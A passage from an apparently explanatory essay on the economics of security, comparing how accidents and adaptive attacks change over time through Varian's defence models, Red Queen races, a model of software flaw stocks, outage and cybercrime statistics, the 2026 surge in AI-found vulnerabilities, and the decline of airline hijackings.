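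An attacker also has to find profitable victims. If one user in 10,000 would be profitable and he needs one success in every 20 attempts, he has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. Stealing a bank password isn't enough, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form the bank cannot recall. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does.

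The number of unfixed flaws is a poor measure of harm, because attackers may find none of them worth exploiting. Harm can also rise without any new flaws if attackers stand to gain more from the existing ones.

Defences also change how hard attackers try. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) finds that, in a model of terrorism, stronger protection can lead an attacker to do less, because attacking has become less worthwhile, or to do more, to make up for a lower chance of success. The second response would cancel some of the benefit of the defence, whereas floods do not adjust in this way when a town builds a higher wall.

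### Defences that many people share

Many defences depend on several people, each of whom would rather leave the work to the others. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases. In the total effort case, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work. In the weakest link case, it depends on whoever does least, just as a city wall is only as good as its lowest point. In the best shot case, it depends only on the largest effort.

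Suppose a system works with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the effort that counts. Each person gains v if it works and pays c per unit of effort. He adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains him, at v · e^(−x) = c. The system then works with probability 1 − c/v.

Let v be 10 for three people whose costs are 1, 2 and 5. They would stop adding effort once reliability reached 90%, 80% and 50% respectively. Under total effort, the others free-ride on the first person's work, and the system is 90% reliable. Under weakest link, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing member, so reliability is at most 50%. If a fourth person joins whose cost is 8, the weakest-link maximum drops to 20%, while the total-effort system stays at 90%. Varian's general result is that adding people tends to make weakest-link systems less reliable and total-effort systems more reliable.

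A system can be only as strong as its weakest part even without an attacker, as when a flood comes in over the lowest part of a wall. An opponent makes such cases more common. If the three sections of a fence withstand 90%, 80% and 50% of blows, a lorry that hits a section at random fails to get through about 73% of the time. A burglar who knows the fence picks the third section and fails half the time.

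The result applies best to a determined attacker with one target. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that a criminal who attacks people in bulk faces their combined efforts to protect themselves. Knowing the name of someone's dog may get the criminal into one bank account, but learning the dogs' names for a million users would cost far more than it earned.

Most real defences combine these cases. Anderson and Moore note in *Information Security Economics* that one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability, whereas testing depends on everyone's combined work. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers.

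### How a defence can win

All this suggests a rough condition for an attack to be worth making:

n · p · G > C + q · F

Here n is the number of targets the attack reaches, p is the chance of success against each, and G is the gain from each success. C is the cost of the attack, q is the chance of getting caught, and F is the attacker's loss from punishment. Defenders can raise the cost, reduce the gain, limit the number of targets or raise the chance of catching the attacker.

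In the example with three routes, closing routes raises the attacker's cost but doesn't stop him until the last one is closed. Cutting the prize from 50 to 9 would make all three unprofitable at once. So would a one-in-five chance of a penalty worth 250 to him, because even the cheapest route would then cost 10 plus an expected penalty of 50. Neither measure requires the defender to know the routes, so switching routes doesn't help the attacker.

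Reversing bank transfers lowers an attacker's prize. Keeping hotel locks off the internet limits their reach, because a thief has to visit each door. Anderson and Moore's example of punishment is Lojack, a system for tracing stolen cars. Once enough owners in a city had installed it, car theft fell sharply because trading in stolen cars had become too dangerous.

In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the outcome depends on which side has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, meaning the cost of a unit of effort divided by the gain from winning. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort he can and the attacks continue. Harm from this attacker may therefore hardly change as defences improve, then drop suddenly once the defender's ratio becomes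 the lower one, whereas aviation accidents have declined by a steady percentage each year. With many attackers, whose costs and aims differ, harm would fall in stages as one group after another gave up.

Attackers who don't want money are harder to deter, but deterrence can still work on some of them. Brown and Cox suggest that publishing credible information about defences may discourage terrorists, though it would not prevent a random failure. The harm these attackers do can also be harder to undo, since a bank can reverse a transfer but the British Army could not have taken back a list of informers once Paddy had read it.

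## Red Queen races: when both sides keep improving

Attackers can keep a technology from getting safer by improving as fast as its defenders do. Security writers call this a Red Queen race. The name comes from evolutionary biology, where the Red Queen hypothesis was meant to explain why species that keep adapting seem no safer from extinction.

### Van Valen's law

In 1973 the University of Chicago biologist Leigh Van Valen published *A New Evolutionary Law*. According to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, he had gathered the lifespans of about 25,000 groups of organisms and looked at how many survived to each age. Among organisms with a similar way of life, a group's chance of dying out stayed about the same however long it had already lasted.

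Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, writes the law as

N(t) = N₀ · e^(−λt)

Here N₀ is the number of species at the start, N(t) is the number left after t million years, and λ is the extinction rate. If λ is 0.1 per million years, half the species die out in about 6.9 million years, and half of the rest in the next 6.9 million. A species that has lasted 50 million years is as likely to die out in the next million as one that has just appeared. Van Valen later added in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* that the rate differs between kinds of organisms.

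This is odd if evolution makes species better adapted, because old species should be harder to kill off. Van Valen's explanation was that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are evolving too. When prey become faster, predators that can't keep up starve, and the survivors are faster too. He took the name from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

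Solé cites laboratory evidence that such races happen, for instance between water fleas and a bacterium that infects them. The law of constant extinction is more doubtful. Palaeontologists soon disputed it, though Solé says it fits some well-preserved groups. Nautilus reports that University of Zurich researchers modelled data from 20,000 fossils of sharks and rays and found that a species' age did affect its risk of extinction. Other biologists give more weight to climate and geology, especially over long periods. Extinction rates would also be constant if species died out by chance, so a constant rate can't show by itself that a race took place.

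As in evolution, only relative improvement counts in security. A better lock is no help if burglars' tools have improved by as much. But mutations arise whether or not they are useful, whereas attackers plan and can even save a flaw to use later. Because they plan, attackers can also be deterred, unlike bacteria.

Another difference is that Van Valen's law compares the extinction risks of old and young species, while a software-like trajectory concerns how harm per use changes from year to year. The law therefore gives no reason to expect harm from attacks to stay flat, and any evidence for that has to come from data on attacks.

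### A learning curve for attackers

Neil Johnson, Spencer Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, looked for a Red Queen race in Afghanistan and Iraq. They used iCasualties, a public database of coalition military deaths, up to the summer of 2010. For each province they marked every day on which insurgents killed at least one soldier, then measured the gaps between those days. They fitted a formula that researchers had used for factories and surgical teams, which get faster with practice:

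τₙ = τ₁ · n^(−b)

If the first fatal day is number 0, τ₁ is the gap before fatal day 1 and τₙ is the gap before fatal day n. The exponent b sets how fast the gaps shrink. The table shows what happens if the first gap is 100 days.

| b | Gap before fatal day 4 | Gap before day 25 | Gap before day 100 | Johnson and colleagues' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 200 days | 500 days | 1,000 days | The military pulls ahead |
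| 0 | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days | The military matches every advance |
| 0.5 | 50 days | 20 days | 10 days | The insurgents edge ahead in fits and starts |
| 1 | 25 days | 4 days | 1 day | The military fails to respond |

The reading comes from a model in which a coin toss moves the insurgents' lead over the military up or down one step on each fatal day. After n fatal days, the lead has typically moved about √n steps from where it began. If fatal days become more frequent in proportion to the lead, the time between them shrinks as 1/√n, which gives b = 0.5. If the military never responds, the lead grows at every step and b = 1. The military is mostly ahead in about half of such races, which would explain why only about half the provinces had enough fatal days to analyse.

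The fitted values of b were spread around 0.5, and they closely followed a straight line:

b = 0.91 · log₁₀(τ₁) − 1.25

Provinces with a longer first gap between fatal days therefore escalated faster. A first gap of 100 days gives b ≈ 0.57, so the gap before the 20th fatal day would be about 18 days. Using only the first gap, Johnson and colleagues predicted later fatal days in Kandahar, Kabul and Farah, some of them years ahead, and the predictions matched the actual dates well.

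The line implies that all the curves cross near the 13th fatal day, at a gap of about 24 days. This may be less remarkable than it looks. A best-fitting line always passes through the average of its points, so provinces with similar averages would produce this pattern even if their slopes were mostly noise.

A positive b means that fatal days came faster, so the insurgents were gaining in that sense. But as Neil Johnson (2011) noted in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events*, it doesn't show which side was learning faster. Insurgents might have learned or recruited more fighters, or the military might have changed its tactics or reduced its numbers. The study also didn't adjust for the number of soldiers deployed. More soldiers could mean more targets, although in Iraq fatal days became rarer after the troop surge.

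### Other explanations of the same curve

*The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, objected to the published study's data. The study had recorded about 440 fatal attacks with homemade bombs in Afghanistan, while military records showed at least 21,000 bombs that had exploded or that soldiers had found. For Iraq, the figures were about 1,200 and 86,000. If insurgents planted far more bombs while soldiers got better at finding them, the number of fatal attacks alone could hide both changes. The post also objected that the model left out civilians, whose support both sides were fighting for.

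In *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2012) studied 910 groups that carried out attacks between 1968 and 2008 and estimated the exponent at 1.0, give or take 0.1. In Johnson's scheme, that exponent would mean governments had hardly responded, but Clauset and Gleditsch attributed it to recruitment.

Suppose every terrorist cell needs 100 days to plan an attack, and each attack attracts enough recruits for one more cell. A group with one cell attacks every 100 days, a group with ten cells every ten days, and a group with 50 cells every two days. The time between attacks shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of cells, even though no cell has become faster and neither side has outwitted the other.

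They had some evidence that size mattered. Among 80 groups with size estimates, larger ones attacked more often. But experts had estimated these sizes only to the nearest power of ten, and the model left out governments' responses. The later part of the curve also describes only groups that survived to keep attacking. Neil Johnson replied that nobody has reliable numbers of insurgents for each province, so nobody can check whether recruitment drove the escalation there.

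Later work found that attacks don't always keep accelerating. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* found that the gaps between attacks shortened during the first half of the run-up to a very deadly attack and lengthened during the second, a pattern no single value of b can describe. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) applied the formula to drone strikes, where the stronger side attacks. The people under attack had no air defences, but they seem to have used vehicles less after 2011, around the time strikes on vehicles peaked.

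Neil Johnson thought that cyberattacks might follow the same pattern. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tried his formula on Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and on two server programs, Apache httpd and Tomcat. They used the dates when programmers fixed vulnerabilities, reasoning that if defenders were winning, the gaps between fixes should grow. The formula explained less than 0.1% of the variation in the gaps for Mozilla, 0.2% for Apache httpd and 8% for Tomcat. Neuhaus and Plattner concluded that they could not confirm a Red Queen race.

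They also found no sign that programmers were running out of flaws to fix. Apache's rate of fixes had been roughly constant since 2007, and Tomcat's was rising. Mozilla's fell by 93%, probably because its developers had moved their work to another code repository. But the rate of fixes can hold steady whichever side is winning, as a small model can show.

### An illustration: the stock of flaws

Neuhaus and Plattner describe vulnerabilities as a reservoir that programmers refill whenever they write new code. The model below illustrates that idea with invented numbers.

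Let S be the number of exploitable flaws that nobody has found yet. Programmers add N new ones a year. Attackers find each remaining flaw at a rate of a per year, and defenders find it at a rate of d. A flaw leaves the stock when either side finds it, on the assumption that defenders fix what they find and that attackers' use of a flaw soon gives it away. The stock then changes as

dS/dt = N − (a + d) · S

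Suppose N = 1,000, a = 0.05 and d = 0.45. The stock settles where discoveries equal new flaws:

1. S = 1,000 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 2,000.
2. Defenders find 0.45 · 2,000 = 900 flaws a year.
3. Attackers find 0.05 · 2,000 = 100 flaws a year.

If each flaw attackers find does the same damage, harm stays at the level caused by 100 flaws a year for as long as the rates hold, even though defenders keep fixing flaws. This happens without either side adapting to the other.

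Suppose a new tool doubles both rates. The stock is still 2,000 at first, so attackers immediately find flaws at a rate of 200 a year. But the faster search reduces the stock to about 1,370 after a year, when attackers are finding 137 a year. In the long run the stock falls to 1,000 and attackers are back to finding 100 a year.

As in Anderson's theorem about open and closed systems, the two gains cancel only after a delay. The model also limits the harm done in the meantime. Even if both rates doubled again and again, attackers would get at most 200 extra flaws in total, a tenth of the original 2,000. In the long run, attackers find

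N · a / (a + d)

flaws a year. Only the number of new flaws and the ratio between the two search rates affect this result. If only the defenders' rate doubles, attackers end with about 53 flaws a year.

### Level, escalation or defenders ahead

A race can therefore end in three ways. In the table, defenders double their search rate to 0.9 in every case, and the outcome depends on how much the attackers improve.

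| Outcome | Attackers' rate | Defenders' finds per year, at first | Attackers' finds per year, at first | Attackers' finds per year, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders pull ahead | 0.05 (unchanged) | 1,800 | 100 | 53 |
| Level | 0.10 (doubled) | 1,800 | 200 | 100 |
| Escalation | 0.20 (quadrupled) | 1,800 | 400 | 182 |

The number of flaws that defenders report jumps from 900 to 1,800 in all three cases. Adding the flaws that attackers find hardly helps tell the cases apart, since the totals would be 1,900, 2,000 and 2,200. Later, each total returns to 1,000, the number of new flaws. The surge in reported vulnerabilities in 2026 is therefore compatible with any of the three outcomes.

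A surge in discoveries may also come from more code. If programmers began adding 2,000 flaws a year and both search rates stayed the same, yearly discoveries would climb to 2,000 over several years and stay there, and attackers' finds would double to 200. A surge caused by faster searching would instead fade as the stock of flaws ran down, but it could take years to tell the two apart.

Escalation can reinforce itself if attackers spend their gains on searching harder for flaws, much as terrorist groups in Clauset and Gleditsch's model gain recruits through attacks. Clauset and Gleditsch expected a labour shortage to limit even cyberattacks unless general artificial intelligence advanced. AI tools that find flaws on their own ease that limit for both attackers and defenders. In the stock model, attackers still can't keep finding more than 1,000 flaws a year, because only 1,000 new ones appear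 each year.

### What to measure

The most useful number is the share of newly found flaws that attackers find first. In the model this is a/(a + d), which starts at 10%. When defenders double their rate, the share immediately drops to about 5% if attackers keep theirs the same, stays at 10% if attackers also double theirs, and rises to 18% if attackers quadruple theirs. Counts of zero-days, the flaws that attackers use before a fix exists, give a rough idea of how many flaws attackers find first. These counts miss flaws that attackers have found but kept secret, so they understate the share.

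Researchers would also need the age of flaws at discovery, which they can often work out from the date when a programmer wrote the faulty code. In the settled model, the average age is 1/(a + d), or two years, so the total search rate is 0.5 a year. With a 10% share for attackers, their rate is 0.05 and the defenders' rate is 0.45. The average age takes time to adjust after a sudden change, so it is less useful during a surge.

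Researchers can use the overlap between independent searches to estimate how many flaws a program contains. Suppose one team finds 200 flaws, another finds 300, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team found 15% of the first team's flaws, so its 300 are probably about 15% of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 2,000. If the teams use similar tools, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

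Finally, researchers would have to estimate harm from the number of flaws, for instance by weighting each flaw by how many people use the program.

### Does new code keep the race going?

If programmers stop adding flaws, so that N = 0, the model's stock of flaws only shrinks. The number attackers find falls from 100 a year to 61 after one year, 8 after five and fewer than one after ten. If attackers searched ten times as hard, they would find about 1,050 of the 2,000 remaining flaws instead of 200, but the flaws would run out sooner. Real flaws differ in how hard they are to find, so the decline would be slower, more like the 1/t curve for software testing, but harm from these flaws would still fall toward zero.

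Some evidence suggests that old code does run out of flaws in this way. Neuhaus and Plattner describe an earlier study of the operating system OpenBSD, in which Ozment and Schechter found that fewer and fewer of the reported vulnerabilities had been there since the first release. Neuhaus and Plattner, who included flaws that programmers added later, found no general decline in fixes. Both results are consistent with new code adding flaws as old ones are fixed, although four software projects are a small sample.

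If ordinary users who find flaws by chance replace the attackers in the model, new code still keeps accidental failures at a constant number a year in the long run, even without an adaptive opponent. Aircraft designs change much more slowly than software, so engineers have time to remove most of a design's faults.

The model covers only harm that needs a new flaw. Attackers could keep exploiting machines whose owners never installed a fix for years after programmers stopped writing new code, and a fraudster who talks an employee into revealing a password doesn't need a flaw in the code.

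## Software: accidents and attacks in the same machines

A data centre can go offline because a battery fails or because a criminal has locked its files, so researchers can use its records to compare accidents with attacks on the same machines. If the four-step argument is right, accidental failures should become rarer while harm from attacks stays level or grows.

### Outages

The Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres, asks operators every year whether they have had an outage with a noticeable impact in the past three years. The share who said yes fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025 (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026, *Annual outage analysis 2026*).

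Those percentages hide part of the improvement, because an operator with five outages counts the same as an operator with one. If outages strike at random r times a year, the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − e^(−3r). When a share p of operators say yes, the implied rate is therefore

r = −ln(1 − p) / 3

| Survey | Operators with an outage in the past three years | Implied outages per operator per year | Fall since the previous survey |
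|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 74% | 0.45 | |
| 2021 | 69% | 0.39 | 13% |
| 2022 | 60% | 0.31 | 22% |
| 2023 | 55% | 0.27 | 13% |
| 2024 | 53% | 0.25 | 5% |
| 2025 | 50% | 0.23 | 8% |

The implied rate fell by about 12% a year, compared with 7.4% a year for the risk of dying on a flight. The conversion is rough because some operators have many more outages than others. The operators who answer also change from year to year, and with about 750 answers the last three-point drop could be chance, but the fall since 2020 is far too large to be chance. Donnellan and colleagues think progress is slowing because computing has become more complex and electricity grids are under strain.

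Most of these outages were accidents. Power failures caused 45% of the most recent serious ones in 2025. Among operators with major network outages, 9% named cyberattacks as one of up to three common causes, as did 15% of those with major software outages. Donnellan and colleagues report that outages connected with information security have increased. Data centres therefore fit the argument so far, although the survey doesn't show how much harm the attacks did.

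The pattern is less clear for telephone and internet companies. European law makes them report serious incidents, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sorts the reports by cause and adds up the user hours lost. Ten people offline for an hour lose ten user hours. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) gives the agency's figures for 2023 and 2024. For 2021, Security Affairs' *ENISA provides data related to major telecom security incidents in 2021* gives the figure for system failures, and an earlier ENISA report gives the total and the share due to human error.

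| Year | System failures | Human errors | Malicious acts | All causes, including storms and floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 363 million | about 4,600 million | 70 million | 5,106 million |
| 2023 | 3,439 million | 181 million | 214 million | 3,906 million |
| 2024 | 548 million | 402 million | 184 million | 1,743 million |

Reported network incidents don't show a steady fall in accidental harm. A few huge failures dominate each year, and the main cause keeps changing. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that networks may be getting more robust, because companies reported a record 188 incidents in 2024 while the hours lost returned to about the level of ten years earlier. But most countries have lowered their reporting thresholds, which adds small incidents to the count, and 2024 was a good year by recent standards.

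The hours users lost to malicious acts show no trend either, at 13 million in 2020, 435 million in 2022 and 184 million in 2024. Over 13 years, malicious acts caused only 114 of 1,930 incidents, and attackers exploited a software vulnerability in about 2% of those 114, or roughly two cases. In 2024, essentially all the malicious losses came from arson and from cut or stolen cables, which better code would not have prevented.

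Attackers' share of incidents can be very different from their share of the harm. Trust service providers are companies that issue electronic signatures and the certificates that let a browser check a website's identity. In that sector, system failures caused more than half of the incidents in 2024, but malicious acts caused more than 92% of the user hours lost, according to ENISA's *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2024* (2025). One bad incident could account for much of that loss, as the telecoms figures show. Even so, estimating attackers' share of the harm from the number of incidents would have given a figure far too low for that year.

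### Does old code run out of flaws?

Outage records contain little information about attackers who steal data without switching anything off. Another way to test the argument is to look at the flaws these attackers might use. If people keep repairing a program without changing it, its flaws should become rarer, as they do in the model of a shrinking stock. Three studies followed real programs to see whether this happened.

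Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, started from a problem with repairs. Publishing a fix warns owners, but it also tells attackers that the flaw exists, and many owners install fixes late. Let C_pub be the harm from attacks after publication, and C_priv the harm from attacks by a criminal who found the flaw first and kept it secret. A researcher who publishes causes C_pub for certain. If he stays silent, the harm is C_priv + C_pub, but only if a criminal finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p. Publishing therefore reduces harm only if

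p · (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks do a quarter as much harm as public ones, p, the chance of rediscovery, must exceed 80%. Such a high chance is plausible only if a program has a limited number of flaws and people are steadily reducing that number.

Rescorla looked for signs of this in the May 2003 edition of a United States government index of vulnerabilities. He counted the flaws found each quarter in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 after their release, and none of the four showed a significant downward trend. He then grouped 1,391 flaws by the year in which they first appeared. Discoveries clearly slowed with age only in the 1999 group. He concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

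That doesn't show that the rate was constant. Each program had only 39 to 111 flaws, so random variation could have hidden a real decline. The index also didn't record when programmers had made each mistake, so Rescorla used the release date of the oldest version listed as affected. He expected versions missing from the index to make flaws look younger than they were, which would exaggerate any decline, but he still didn't find one.

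In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter read the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, to work out when each of 140 vulnerabilities had entered the program. They examined every version from May 1998 to November 2005. The 1998 version already contained 87 of the vulnerabilities, partly because at least 61% of the code in the last version they studied had not changed since then.

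People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a drop too large to be chance. Of the seven reliability formulas that Ozment and Schechter tried, only Musa's logarithmic model fitted well. In that model, the rate of discovery eventually falls in inverse proportion to time (1/t), like the rate of accidental software failures. The fitted rate fell from one old flaw every 20 days to one every 42, and would take about another 14 years of similar searching to halve again. The model implied that about a third of the old flaws were still there.

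Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were searching or how hard. If researchers had lost interest in code from 1998, reports of flaws in it would have fallen even if the flaws remained. OpenBSD is also a favourable case, because few projects are so careful.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of the Firefox browser. They collected 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox, and used a program to trace the lines changed by each fix back to the release that introduced them. In both systems the number of known flaws per line of code fell over time. Reports of OpenBSD flaws also became less frequent, from about 149 in the first seven and a half years, or 20 a year, to 114 in the next fourteen and a half, or eight a year.

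Flaws per line of new code rose and fell from release to release with no downward trend, so the gains came from repairing existing code. Firefox, which issued a new version about every six weeks, had on average about 12 times as many undiscovered flaws per line as OpenBSD.

The main weakness of this design is that it counts only the flaws people have found. Half of OpenBSD's flaws lasted more than 477 days, and a tenth lasted more than seven years. If every release contained ten flaws, a count made 477 days after the newest release would include all ten from an old release but only five from the new one, so the software would appear to have improved when it hadn't. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the most recent releases. Undiscovered flaws cannot explain the lower density of OpenBSD releases that were already many years old when the study ended.

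Mistakes in handling memory were among the most common flaws in both programs, and they take a long time to find. Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined 682 open-source projects and found that buffer overflows, one such mistake, typically survived for 781 days, the longest of the ten most common types of flaw.

Google has tried to stop making these mistakes in Android, its phone operating system. From about 2019, its programmers wrote more and more of the new code in languages that prevent them, and left most of the old code alone. Google reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and from 223 a year to fewer than 50. The stock model predicts such a fall when programmers add fewer flaws while people keep finding the old ones. The figures don't show whether fewer Android users came to harm, because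 they only count flaws, and attackers could have moved to other kinds.

These studies do not refute the four-step argument's claim that adversarial harm does not follow a learning curve. But they do show that flaws in unchanging code follow one, at least in well-maintained programs, even though attackers are also looking for them.

### What attackers took

Losses from crime rose during this repair work. Americans reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The centre received over a million complaints, compared with 288,000 in 2015, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*.

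Complaints grew about 13% a year over the decade, so complaints per unit of internet use fell only if use grew faster. That is possible, since internet use expanded quickly. But losses rose 26% between 2024 and 2025, and few measures of internet use grow that fast in a year, so losses per unit of use almost certainly rose.

The figures also depend on how much people report. The news site CyberScoop points out that the FBI counts only what victims submit, and an unknown number of victims submit nothing. If victims have become more willing to complain, some of the long rise comes from more reporting, not more crime. Reporting alone could explain a jump of a quarter in one year only if that willingness had risen sharply.

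Fraud made up $17.7 billion of the losses, or 85%. More than $11 billion came from complaints involving cryptocurrency. Ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, accounted for $32.3 million in about 3,600 complaints, according to Security Point Break (2026), a security news site. The FBI says the true figure is higher, because many victims leave out lost business and the cost of repairs. Even a hundred times the reported ransomware losses would be less than a fifth of the fraud losses.

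Most of this money therefore went to people who deceived their victims. Fixing software could not have reduced these losses, so they are poor evidence that attackers adapt to software fixes and better evidence that attackers go where the reward is. The FBI had some success in reducing that reward. In 2025 its recovery team tried to stop $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers and froze 58% of it.

Software flaws matter more when the target is an organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* describes the agency's analysis of 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025. Of the intrusions, 60% began with deceptive messages and 21% with exploited vulnerabilities. Even if every flaw had been removed and no attacker had changed method, about four in five intrusions could still have happened.

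The narrowest measure of the race between attackers and defenders over software flaws is the number of zero-days. Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 in 2025, and the total stayed between 60 and 100 a year for five years. It neither fell, as a learning curve would suggest, nor grew with the amount of software. Zero-days per program or per user probably declined, but harm per user may not have, because a zero-day in a popular product can affect millions of people while another affects only a handful.

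### The surge of 2026

By 13 November 2026, public databases had added more than 100,000 numbered vulnerabilities that year, over twice as many as in all of 2025. Most came from searches that used AI. Attackers had exploited about 1,400 of the total, or 1.4%.

One view is that defenders are finally using up the supply of flaws. The OpenBSD studies support this view, because they found that searching makes old flaws rarer, and AI searches much faster than people did. The duplicate reports that Linux and Samba maintainers now receive also support it, since independent searchers would rarely find the same flaw if a very large number remained.

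Duplicate discoveries also change Rescorla's calculation. At the 12.7% rediscovery rate that Herr and colleagues measured, publishing a flaw reduces harm only if secret attacks would do at least about seven times as much damage as public ones. If a third of flaws are rediscovered, as Bagnall estimates for Samba, the threshold falls to twice as much. Most people who rediscover a flaw are other defenders, so the chance that a criminal finds it is lower than either figure. Even so, these rates strengthen the case for searching for flaws and publishing them.

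The opposing view is that AI makes both sides faster, and that attackers benefit first. Attackers don't have to find a flaw themselves if defenders have just announced it. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, estimated that the average time attackers took to exploit a newly fixed flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023.

That change matters to a company that installs fixes once a month, because a fix released on a random day can wait up to 30 days. The company was always in time when attackers needed 63 days, but now that they need five days, it is late for five fixes in six. Doubling the number of fixes makes the problem worse if staff can't test and install them as fast as they come out.

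Open-source projects have a further difficulty, because anyone can see a repair as soon as a programmer makes it. In over half of the cases Li and Paxson studied, the repair was visible more than a week before the public announcement. They also found that 21% of flaws had no fix when they became public, and a quarter of those were still unfixed 30 days later. Their data end in 2016, before AI could help attackers or defenders.

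In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap AI models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but of familiar kinds, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

This supports the second view in the short run, since a year of record repairs had not yet reduced attacks. It does not refute the first view, because the stock model predicts that when both sides speed up, the number of flaws attackers find will rise temporarily, then return to the old level or below it. The agency's remark about good practice also suggests that many victims were attacked through problems that somebody already knew how to prevent, so removing every unknown flaw would not have helped them.

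The 2026 count of zero-days will be a better test of whether attackers or defenders are searching faster. If attackers' searches have sped up as much as defenders', zero-days should roughly double at first, to about 180. A total within the old range of 60 to 100 would mean that defenders had found most of the extra flaws before attackers could use them. A rise in attacks on published flaws would reflect how slowly owners install fixes more than who is searching faster.

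### When the defence causes the accident

Installing repairs faster carries its own risk. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update meant to help its software recognise new forms of attack. An error in the update, not an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including those of airlines and hospitals.

CrowdStrike sent the update to all its customers at once, so this accident did the kind of simultaneous damage that otherwise requires an attacker. Companies can avoid this by trying an update on a few machines first, but the rest stay open to attack for as long as the trial lasts.

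Li and Paxson measured how often security fixes go wrong. They gathered 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities and looked for those that later needed more work.

1. They found 682 vulnerabilities with more than one change to the code.
2. In 242 cases, programmers had made all the changes within 24 hours, so Li and Paxson assumed that they had simply split one repair into parts.
3. From the other 440, they picked 50 at random and read them. In 26 the first fix had left part of the hole open, and in 17 it had broken something else. Four had done both.
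4. Applied to all 440, those proportions give about 230 incomplete fixes and 150 harmful ones, or 7% and 5% of the 3,094 vulnerabilities.

Programmers typically took half a year to finish an incomplete repair and about a month to undo the damage from a harmful one. The percentages come from only 50 cases, but they are probably too low, because Li and Paxson could find a later correction only if its description mentioned the original fix. Security fixes are not necessarily worse than others. Li and Paxson cite earlier work that found problems in 9% of ordinary bug fixes in three Java projects and 15% to 25% of those in several versions of Linux.

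If the 5% rate held for 100,000 vulnerabilities with one fix each, about 5,000 fixes would break something, compared with fewer than 2,500 in 2025. This is a rough estimate, because not every reported vulnerability gets fixed and AI-written fixes may be better or worse than those of 2016.

The outage records show the same problem on a larger scale, though they don't separate security fixes from other changes. European telephone and internet users lost 2,731 million hours to faulty software updates in 2023, 70% of all hours lost that year, and about 520 million in 2024. Donnellan and colleagues also count disruption from patching among the outages that data centre operators attribute to information security.

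A company deciding whether to install fixes at once can compare the risk of a bad update with the risk of an attack. On the figures above, about five of every 100 fixes would break something, and one or two would close a flaw that attackers use against somebody. If those attackers were certain to strike this company too, installing everything immediately would be worthwhile only if an attack did more than about 3.6 times as much damage as a bad update. If the chance were one in ten, an attack would have to do more than about 36 times as much. Hurrying therefore makes more sense for a hospital whose records criminals could lock, and waiting a few days makes more sense for a business with little to steal.

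## Attacks that declined and accidents that did not

Airline hijacking has become rare, which shows that attackers do not always keep pace with defenders. The Aviation Safety Network counted 78 hijackings worldwide in 1970, according to the travel trade magazine Prevue Meetings (2023). Airlines made 9.4 million flights that year, according to IndexMundi's *World* page of air transport statistics, so about one flight in 120,000 was hijacked. From 2009 to mid-2023 there were never more than five hijackings a year, and five would be one in 7.8 million flights at 2019 traffic levels.

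Hijackings therefore became at least 65 times rarer per flight, while a passenger's overall risk of dying fell 39-fold over a similar period. Deaths fell fairly steadily, but the counts in Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today* show that hijackings fell in two steps.

| Period | Hijackings a year worldwide | Hijackings per million flights |
|---|---|---|
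| 1968–1972 | 61 on average | about 6.5 |
| 1973–2001 | 20 to 40 in most years | 2 to 4 at the start, falling as flights multiplied |
| 2009–2023 | 0 to 5 | at most 0.13, at the number of flights in 2019 |

Varian's model of one attacker and one defender allows for such sudden drops, which come when attacking stops being worthwhile.

### The search at the gate

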